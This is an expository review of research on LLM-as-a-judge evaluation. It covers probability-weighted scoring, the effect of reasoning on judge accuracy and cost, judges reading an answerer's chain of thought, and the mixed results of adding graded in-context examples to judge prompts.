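A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a judge scoring from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each score, even though it prints only one score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compares the most likely score with the average of all the scores weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a judge gives each of two answers a 70% chance of scoring 7, and puts the other 30% on 8 for the first answer and 6 for the second. The answers tie on their most likely score, but the first has the higher average, 7.3 against 6.7. If the judge reasons before scoring and becomes almost certain of 7 for both, the averages converge and its slight preference disappears.

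Reasoning narrowed the spread of possible scores for a single answer in every combination of model and format the study measured. This spread reflects the judge's uncertainty about that answer, not the range of scores across a set of answers. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, reasoning cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

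The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs on which the judge picked the right answer, using the probability-weighted average.

| Judge | Format | With reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Separate scores | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Separate scores | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | Separate scores | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | Direct choice | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct choice | 74.2 | 68.6 |
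| Prometheus 2 7B | Direct choice | 69.7 | 48.8 |

Small models scored individual answers better without reasoning but needed it to choose between two answers. When Prometheus chose without reasoning, it did no better than guessing. Comparing two long texts in a single step is probably too hard for a model this small. The judges wrote only brief explanations, and none was trained to reason at length, so these results are weak evidence about models that are.

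The narrowing also affects yes/no judges. When the judge reasons first, the probability of "Yes" fails to identify doubtful verdicts for a person to check. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) explains that the judge has already stated its conclusion in the reasoning, and the verdict merely copies it. A probability of 99% then shows that the judge copied its conclusion reliably, not that the conclusion is sound. Sampling several chains and counting how many accept the answer recovers some of the lost information, but takes more compute.

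### Where reasoning models judge better

Researchers can turn reasoning on or off in Qwen 3 models, which lets them compare the two modes without changing the model. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this with three small versions on RewardBench, showing every pair of answers in both orders. Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10 points for all three. The table gives the results for the largest, which has 4 billion parameters.

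| Set-up | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Seven graded examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Written criteria | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| Reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |

Nearly all of the gain came from hard chat comparisons and reasoning tasks. On safety, written criteria worked better than reasoning, probably because the judge has to apply a policy that it cannot work out by reasoning. The smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) scored below 50% on hard chat and safety even when it reasoned, so reasoning cannot make up for a model too weak for the task.

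Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge harder to mislead. When the researchers reversed the order of the answers, its verdict stayed the same in 91% of pairs with reasoning and 83% without. When another model had padded the worse answer with extra words, the judge's consistency was 83% with reasoning and 74% without.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench and two other sets of answer pairs. Reasoning improved verdicts a lot on mathematics and code, but only slightly on knowledge and safety questions, where it sometimes made them worse. In the individual cases the researchers read, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify intermediate steps, was redundant when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when it led the judge to consider irrelevant factors. This last problem may explain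 why GPT-4 improved when Verga and colleagues told it not to "overthink".

The two studies are compatible. RewardBench has no category for factual knowledge, so its 10-point average gain cannot show whether reasoning helps a judge with factual questions, such as who wrote a novel. In both studies, the judge picks the better of two answers, usually without a reference. Reasoning probably helps less when a judge has a short answer and a clear reference, because deciding whether "Tulsa" matches "Tulsa, Oklahoma" takes much less checking than deciding which of two programs has a bug.

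Even then, reasoning may bring some gain by helping a judge apply the instruction it has received instead of giving the answer it remembers. When Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones, the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B followed the new reference much more reliably than the ordinary version. The two versions also differ in their training, so this is a less clean test than switching reasoning on and off in the same model.

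Several other comparisons suggest that weaker judges benefit most:

- *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of text and images, found clear gains from reasoning for models with 8 billion parameters but limited gains for larger ones.
- *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that judges wrote before their verdict. On difficult comparisons, weaker models such as Qwen 3 30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly.
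- *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* varied the amount of reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the reference grades rose from 72% at the lowest setting to 84% at the highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 84% when it wrote about four times as much reasoning.

Extra reasoning changed ten of Gemini's 200 verdicts on the proofs, but it introduced as many mistakes as it fixed and raised the cost from $7.07 to $28.61. The default setting already included about 2,400 tokens of reasoning per proof, so this result doesn't show how well Gemini would grade with no reasoning.

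Estimates of how much reasoning adds to a model's workload depend on what researchers measure. Jayarao and colleagues report that reasoning took 1.8 times as much computation for the 4-billion-parameter model, while seven examples took about 8 times as much. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens instead, and found that the same model used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many when it reasoned, depending on the dataset. The first measure is probably lower because it includes the computation needed to read the prompt, which is the same with or without reasoning. The token count is likely to be a better guide to the bill for someone who pays separately for each token a model writes.

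When a judge grades against a reference answer, the extra cost of chain-of-thought can be modest if the reasoning is short. In *xVerify* (2025), GPT-4o graded 200 answers to each of four types of question for $1.48 without chain-of-thought and $2.45 with it, an increase of about two-thirds.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small program to decide when the judge should reason. On data similar to the program's training data, this was as accurate as always reasoning and cost roughly half as much to run. A simple version for question answering would be to ask for reasoning only on long answers, but this could favour models that write them, because reasoning made the judge more lenient on EVOUNA.

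### When the judge reads the answerer's reasoning

Reasoning models produce their own chain of thought before they answer, and a researcher may pass it to the judge along with the answer. This could help the judge, since the chain of thought may reveal a guess or a mistake, but it could also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this on 500 questions from Natural Questions. Qwen 3 8B answered 23.2% of them correctly. The judges saw no reference answers and gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning. Another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, labelled each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference. The first two columns of figures show how often each judge agreed with those labels. The other columns, calculated from the published figures, separate the two kinds of error.

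| Judge | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, with the answerer's reasoning | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 58.2% | 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 63.4% | 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

Qwen 3 8B accepted almost every answer once it could read the answerer's reasoning. The stronger judges became stricter, which Tu and colleagues describe as using the reasoning selectively. That description is partly true, because a capable judge can use hints in the reasoning. In one case, the answerer gave 1958 as the year Toyota came to the United States, but its reasoning mentioned that some sources say 1957, which is the reference answer.

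However, the agreement figures overstate how well the stronger judges did. Because 76.8% of the answers were wrong, a program that rejected every answer would have reached 76.8% agreement, more than GPT-4o or DeepSeek achieved. Claude's agreement rose by 8 points, but the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%, and its balanced error rose from 19% to 26%. Of these four judges, only DeepSeek had a lower balanced error than before, down from 27% to 24%.

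The opposite problem occurs on GSM8K's school mathematics questions, where 94% of the answers were correct. Qwen 3 8B's agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning, but only because it accepted 99% of the answers. High agreement on easy questions therefore doesn't show that a judge is checking the answers.

The judges were also less sceptical when the reasoning came from DeepSeek V3.1, which was better at answering the questions, and every judge accepted more answers, including wrong ones.

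Tu and colleagues then added four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit in days, to the beginning of each chain of reasoning and left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and Qwen 3 8B's fell from 91.0% to 61.0%. Putting the same statements at the end lowered the rates less, to 39.2% and 86.0%. The judges were therefore partly grading how smoothly the reasoning read.

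A reference answer would probably protect a judge from much of this, because the judge could compare the final answer with it instead of deciding whether the argument was convincing. But when only the answer's correctness matters, there is little reason to risk showing the judge the answerer's reasoning. A program can remove it and pass on only the final answer, which also makes grading cheaper. The reasoning belongs in the judge's prompt when the judge is grading it too, as in a mathematical proof.

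## Showing the judge graded examples

A researcher can show a judge answers that people have already graded, instead of asking it to reason. Each in-context example usually contains a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict. The judge reads the examples as part of its prompt before grading, so they affect only the verdicts it gives with that prompt and don't change the judge itself.

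Results are mixed on whether graded examples help. They made GPT-4 agree much more with human raters on one set of short answers, but three other judges agreed less with people on another set when they had examples.

### What examples can convey

Here is an invented prompt with two examples, followed by the answer that the judge has to grade:

> Decide whether the answer is correct according to the reference. Reply Yes or No.
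>
> Question: When did the Berlin Wall fall? Reference: 9 November 1989. Answer: It fell on the ninth of November, 1989. Verdict: Yes
>
> Question: When did the Titanic sink? Reference: 15 April 1912. Answer: April 1912. Verdict: No
>
> Question: When did Queen Victoria die? Reference: 22 January 1901. Answer: 1901. Verdict:

The instruction doesn't cover an answer that is true but less precise than the reference, so a judge could reasonably accept or reject "1901". The Titanic example suggests the judge should answer No. The Berlin Wall example shows that different wording is acceptable, and both examples show that the judge should reply with one word.

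A researcher who wants the judge to agree with human raters might need to change the second verdict to Yes for another dataset. In the 2023 study of Natural Questions, for example, human raters accepted "1960" where the reference was "July 4, 1960".

A graded example usually includes a verdict but no reason for it. The judge might learn from the Titanic example that dates must be complete, or that any answer shorter than the reference is wrong. The second rule would also reject "Tulsa" when the reference is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". A written rule is clearer if the researcher knows the rule, but examples are more useful when the researcher has the raters' verdicts and can't easily describe how the raters reached them.

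The judge may also learn less from the examples than the researcher intended. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models used examples as cues about the possible labels and the output format. A judge could learn from the prompt above to answer Yes or No and still apply its own standard to dates.

### Where examples helped

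Verga and colleagues found the clearest gain from graded examples. They tried several prompts on GPT-4 because it had agreed with human raters less than the smaller judges did. For Natural Questions, they had 688 answers, each labelled by the majority vote of three people.

| GPT-4's prompt | Kappa with people |
|---|---|
| Instruction, no examples | 0.518 |
| Ten examples as chat messages, with the instruction | 0.561 |
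| Ten examples, no instruction | 0.594 |
| Ten examples and the instruction (standard prompt) | 0.627 |
| Same, with the instruction in a separate system message | 0.637 |
| Ten examples and a rewritten instruction not to overthink | 0.725 |

Every prompt with examples did better than the one without, and examples alone did better than the instruction alone. The smallest differences in the table could be due to chance. The comparison also slightly favours examples, because the researchers tried sets of 8, 10 and 16 examples and kept the set that worked best on a separate batch of labelled answers. They didn't tune the zero-shot prompt in the same way.

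GPT-4 could also learn from the examples that the raters followed the reference even when it was wrong, which the instruction did not mention. The raters marked five of the ten answers correct and five incorrect, and at least two of the answers they rejected were true. One question asked who played Ben Stone's son in *Law & Order*. The answer correctly named Philip Winchester, but the reference named Michael Moriarty, who played Stone himself. Another asked who played John Connor in the original *Terminator*. The answer correctly said that the character never appears in that film, while the reference named an actor from a later one.

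This fits Verga and colleagues' suspicion that GPT-4 was relying on its own knowledge, which they call "over-reasoning". In their rewritten instruction, they told GPT-4 not to overthink, to study the examples, and to accept any answer that contained the meaning of the reference. The new wording raised kappa by about 0.07, and small formatting changes added about 0.03.

The result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The new instruction also defined a correct answer more clearly, which could have raised agreement by itself. GPT-4 had to reply with a single word under both versions, so it wrote no reasoning that the instruction could have shortened. If the explanation is right, the errors came from the standard GPT-4 applied rather than the length of its reasoning. A more direct test would check whether its errors were concentrated on questions where its own answer differed from the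 reference. The later experiments with deliberately wrong references found this weakness in GPT-4o.

With the rewritten prompt, GPT-3.5's kappa fell from about 0.73 to 0.51, which lowered the three-judge panel's kappa from 0.763 to 0.699. The advice that the task "comes down to just soft matching" may have led GPT-3.5 to accept almost any answer, but Verga and colleagues don't report which errors increased. A prompt tuned on one judge needs to be tested again before it is used with another.

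Other gains were smaller or harder to attribute to the examples. In the EVOUNA study, four examples raised GPT-3.5's agreement with people by about 6 points on Bing Chat's long answers but made little difference on short ones. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score school essays on separate criteria, such as organisation and word choice. They then added background information and three sample essays to the prompt. On one of the essay tasks, GPT-4o's agreement with people improved on all five criteria, with Kendall's τ rising by 0.05 to 0.11. Llama's stayed the same on one criterion and fell slightly on the other four. Because the researchers added the examples and background information together, the result doesn't show how much the examples contributed.

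### Where examples made little difference or did harm

Ho and colleagues' original reading-comprehension prompt included six graded examples and the passage each question was about. They tried four variations on it. The table shows the average Pearson correlation with human verdicts across eight answerers.

| Prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six examples, with the passage (original) | 0.653 | 0.750 | 0.847 |
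| Two examples, with the passage | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.850 |
| No examples, with the passage | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.877 |
| Six examples, without the passage | 0.762 | 0.820 | 0.909 |
| Original with different wording | 0.702 | 0.765 | 0.854 |

All three judges agreed more with people when they had no examples, by 0.14 for the weakest judge and 0.03 for the strongest. Ho and colleagues conclude that the wording and set-up of the prompt have little effect. That conclusion is reasonable for Qwen but not for Mistral. They suggest that examples and passages matter less here because comparing two short answers is simple.

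That could explain why examples don't help, but not why they make grading worse. A more likely reason is that the examples and the graded cases had different formats. To save space, the researchers left the passages out of the examples but kept them in the cases. Removing either the examples or the passages from the cases ends this mismatch, and each change produced a similar improvement. With two examples, the mismatch remained and the correlations stayed low.

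The study's abstract recommends grading without examples or a passage, but the published results don't include that combination. It may well work best, though the gains from dropping each may not add together if both come from removing the same mismatch.

van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, tested examples on a much wider range of work. Their 29 tasks included rating translations, summaries and the coherence of written reasoning. The prompt contained one example of each possible label, always one on which the human raters had agreed. Compared with no examples, average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.1 for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4 for Llama 3 70B.

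These averages combine large gains and large losses on individual tasks. Mixtral's accuracy rose from 39% to 86% in judging the coherence of one set of explanations and fell from 69% to 12% in judging whether summaries were consistent with their sources. Claude's average would have fallen slightly without one task, judging the fluency of summaries, where its accuracy rose from 5% to 36%. On Feedback-QA, the task closest to question answering, Claude gained about 1 point and the other two judges lost 2 to 3.

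Van den Burg and colleagues suggest that the examples made the prompts too long or complex for the models to follow. Another reason may be that only examples on which people agreed were chosen. These are reliable but probably also the clearest cases, so they show little about how raters grade borderline answers.

A third test measured consistency. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed a judge two similar answers to each of 80 questions, in both orders. They then added three examples to the prompt, one in which the first answer was better, one in which the second was better, and one in which the two tied.

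| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, no examples | With three examples | Favours the first answer, no examples → examples | Favours the second answer, no examples → examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 63.7% | 75.0% → 21.2% | 0.0% → 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 55.0% | 50.0% → 16.2% | 1.2% → 28.7% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 77.5% | 30.0% → 10.0% | 5.0% → 12.5% |

All three judges became more consistent, but GPT-3.5 went from favouring the first answer to favouring the second. The examples included a tie, which may explain part of the gain in consistency. The same model had written both answers in each pair, so the two were often almost equal, and a judge that called more ties would automatically be more consistent.

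GPT-4's agreement with people was similar with and without the examples, although Zheng and colleagues give no figure. They had also used GPT-4 to write the verdicts in the examples, so the examples could add little to the information the model already had about human preferences. The prompt with examples cost four times as much, and the researchers kept the zero-shot version for their main tests.

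### Correcting the labels instead

Van den Burg and colleagues had more success when they left the prompt alone and translated the judge's labels afterwards. For most tasks, they took 100 answers that both the judge and people had labelled. They present the method as a regression, but it amounts to a lookup table. If *n*ₖ is the number of answers to which the judge gave label *k*, and *n*ₖⱼ is the number of those to which people gave label *j*, the program replaces *k* with whichever *j* has the largest share

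*n*ₖⱼ / *n*ₖ

In one task, a nurse often labelled a chatbot's replies "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious". Claude matched the nurse on only 6% of replies, and on 9% when the prompt included an example of each label. Translating Claude's labels raised agreement to 80%. Across all 29 tasks, Claude's average gain was about 10 points and its median gain about 5, based on the published figures.

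The largest gains may be less useful than they look. After translation, all three judges scored about 80% on the fluency of summaries and about 85% on the risk level of medical questions. Such similar scores from different models suggest that the program was giving nearly every item the most common human label. When one label dominates, that would produce high accuracy but a kappa close to zero.

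The method can't make a yes/no judge better at telling good answers from bad ones, because with two labels the program can only keep the judge's verdicts, reverse them all or give every answer the same verdict. Changing which answers the judge accepts requires changing the judge or the prompt.

### Choosing the examples

Ten examples chosen at random may all be easy cases or all be accepted answers. Verga and colleagues drew their examples at random from human-labelled answers but set three conditions. Each family of answering models had to supply at least one accepted and one rejected answer, and people had to disagree with string matching on at least one example. The last condition ensured that a judge couldn't reproduce every verdict by looking for the reference string.

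They first graded the other questions using examples from their multi-hop tests, but introduced this procedure after agreement with people was relatively low. They suspected this was because the answers in the examples were written in a different style from the answers being graded, but they give no figures for the two sets.

Human-labelled examples can contain mistakes too. In Verga and colleagues' TriviaQA prompt, one question asks for the more common name of the Poor Ladies of San Damiano, a religious order. The answer given is "Poor Clares", with the reference, "Franciscan Clarist Order", listed among the order's other names. The prompt labels this answer False, though it is right and arguably contains the reference. The judges still reached kappas of 0.84 to 0.90 on TriviaQA with this prompt, so one doubtful example in eight did no obvious damage.

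A researcher can also choose examples by similarity. Huynh and colleagues describe an earlier essay-scoring study that represented each essay as a vector and gave the judge the three nearest graded essays. This makes the examples relevant, but each answer gets a different prompt, and the nearest examples may all have the same score. A researcher can instead group similar labelled answers and take an example from each group, so that one fixed prompt covers more kinds of answer.

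Researchers can also add some of the judge's past errors to the prompt, along with the human verdicts. These examples address known weaknesses, such as accepting incomplete answers. But the judge could overcorrect if it sees only exceptions, so the prompt needs some ordinary cases too. Researchers must also test the new prompt on different answers.

Adding more examples avoids some of these choices but makes the prompt longer. Huynh and colleagues reduced the sample essays from 10–18 to 3, chosen to represent high, medium and low scores. The correlation (τ) between GPT-4o's scores and human scores fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on one essay task and from 0.695 to 0.687 on another. Llama's correlation barely changed on the first task.

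Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, gave GPT-4o up to 512 examples. The model scored Llama 3 70B's solutions to 200 school mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Without examples, nearly half its scores changed when it graded the same solutions again. Its scores became more consistent as the number of examples grew, but levelled off above 128 examples, when the prompt was about 50,000 characters long. The improvement depended on including earlier verdicts and explanations. Adding more questions and solutions without verdicts had almost no effect.

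However, GPT-4o had written those verdicts and explanations itself, so the examples mostly showed the judge how it had scored similar solutions before. Song and colleagues argue that consistency matters most because fully accurate evaluation is hard to achieve. But a judge can be consistently wrong, as Tiwari found with two small models. Song and colleagues checked quality by having GPT-4o compare explanations written with and without the examples. It preferred those written with them, but it was judging its own work. Every problem in the test had a known answer, so the researchers could have checked whether correct solutions got higher scores.

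### Examples that conflict with the judge's own standard

Even well-chosen examples may have little effect if the judge already has a firm standard of its own. Alloula and colleagues studied a related problem by changing the written safety policy for 13 judges that classified requests to chatbots as safe or unsafe. They did not add graded examples, so their results apply here only by analogy.

One altered policy classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another classed even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. In a test on French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts under the new policies, but they changed only about 5% on average. Removing the policy barely changed their accuracy, measured against the original policy. The judges had apparently been using a standard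 learned in training, which happened to be close to the written one.

The researchers then asked the judges to sort the same requests into categories 1 and 2, with the same definitions but no mention of safety. More than twice as many verdicts changed. Most judges could also apply an absurd policy that made only ball sports unsafe. So the judges could generally follow a new rule, but had more trouble when it conflicted with the usual meanings of "safe" and "unsafe".

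The judges did use new information when they had little prior knowledge. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 requests containing slang or events from after July 2024. Adding short explanations of the unfamiliar terms raised the average F1 score for the safety verdicts by 0.06. The explanations gave no consistent benefit on the other requests, where most judges probably knew the terms already.

For question answering, this suggests that an example is more likely to work when it settles a point on which the judge has no strong tendency, such as whether a date needs a day. It's less likely to make a judge reject an answer that it would otherwise treat as true. Labels such as "matches" and "doesn't match" might help by avoiding the judge's existing standard for "correct", but Alloula and colleagues didn't test this. Developers train models heavily on safety, so examples may well be less effective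 at teaching judges new safety rules than new rules about dates.

### Why the results differ

Differences in model strength explain some of the conflict. Examples did the most harm to Ho and colleagues' weakest judge, and the added material in the essay study helped GPT-4o but not Llama. But examples sometimes help weak judges too. GPT-3.5 graded Bing Chat's answers better with examples, and seven examples improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge's choices between answers, although reasoning helped it more and took less computation.

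In both Verga and colleagues' study and Ho and colleagues', the judge compared an answer with a short reference, so the simplicity of the task doesn't explain why their results differ. Verga and colleagues describe the task as little more than fuzzy string matching.

Prompt length is also a poor explanation for the harm in Ho and colleagues' test. Two examples without passages added little text to a prompt that already contained a whole passage, but Mistral's correlation was 0.13 lower with them. Four more examples made almost no difference. Length could still have mattered in van den Burg and colleagues' tasks, where one example might include a long text and its summary.

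A mismatch between the examples and the graded cases is the explanation that best fits Ho and colleagues' results, and it agrees with what Verga and colleagues suspected about their reused examples. The judges in the two studies also had different amounts to learn. Verga and colleagues' examples showed the judge that raters followed the reference answer even when it was wrong. Ho and colleagues' judges didn't need to learn this, because questions with wrong references had been removed.

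Researchers could separate these explanations by running several prompts on the same human-labelled answers, using both weak and strong judges. The examples would include a passage in half the prompts, and so would the cases to be graded. Some prompts would replace the examples with unrelated text of the same length, and others with a rule stating what the examples imply.

| Explanation | Expected result |
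|---|---|
| Model strength | The same examples help strong judges and hurt weak ones, even when the formats match |
| Task simplicity | Examples help on borderline answers and change little on clear ones |
| Prompt length | Unrelated text does as much harm as the examples |
| Mismatch | The harm disappears when examples and cases have the same format and style |
| An unstated convention | The written rule works about as well as the examples |

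Another test would be to reverse the verdicts in the graded examples. If the judge's own verdicts hardly changed, it would be using the examples mainly for their format.

If two prompts lead to different verdicts on 8% of answers and one is 3 percentage points more accurate overall, the test would need about 700 labelled answers for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers should also repeat each condition with several randomly drawn sets of examples, because a single set could be unusually good or bad.
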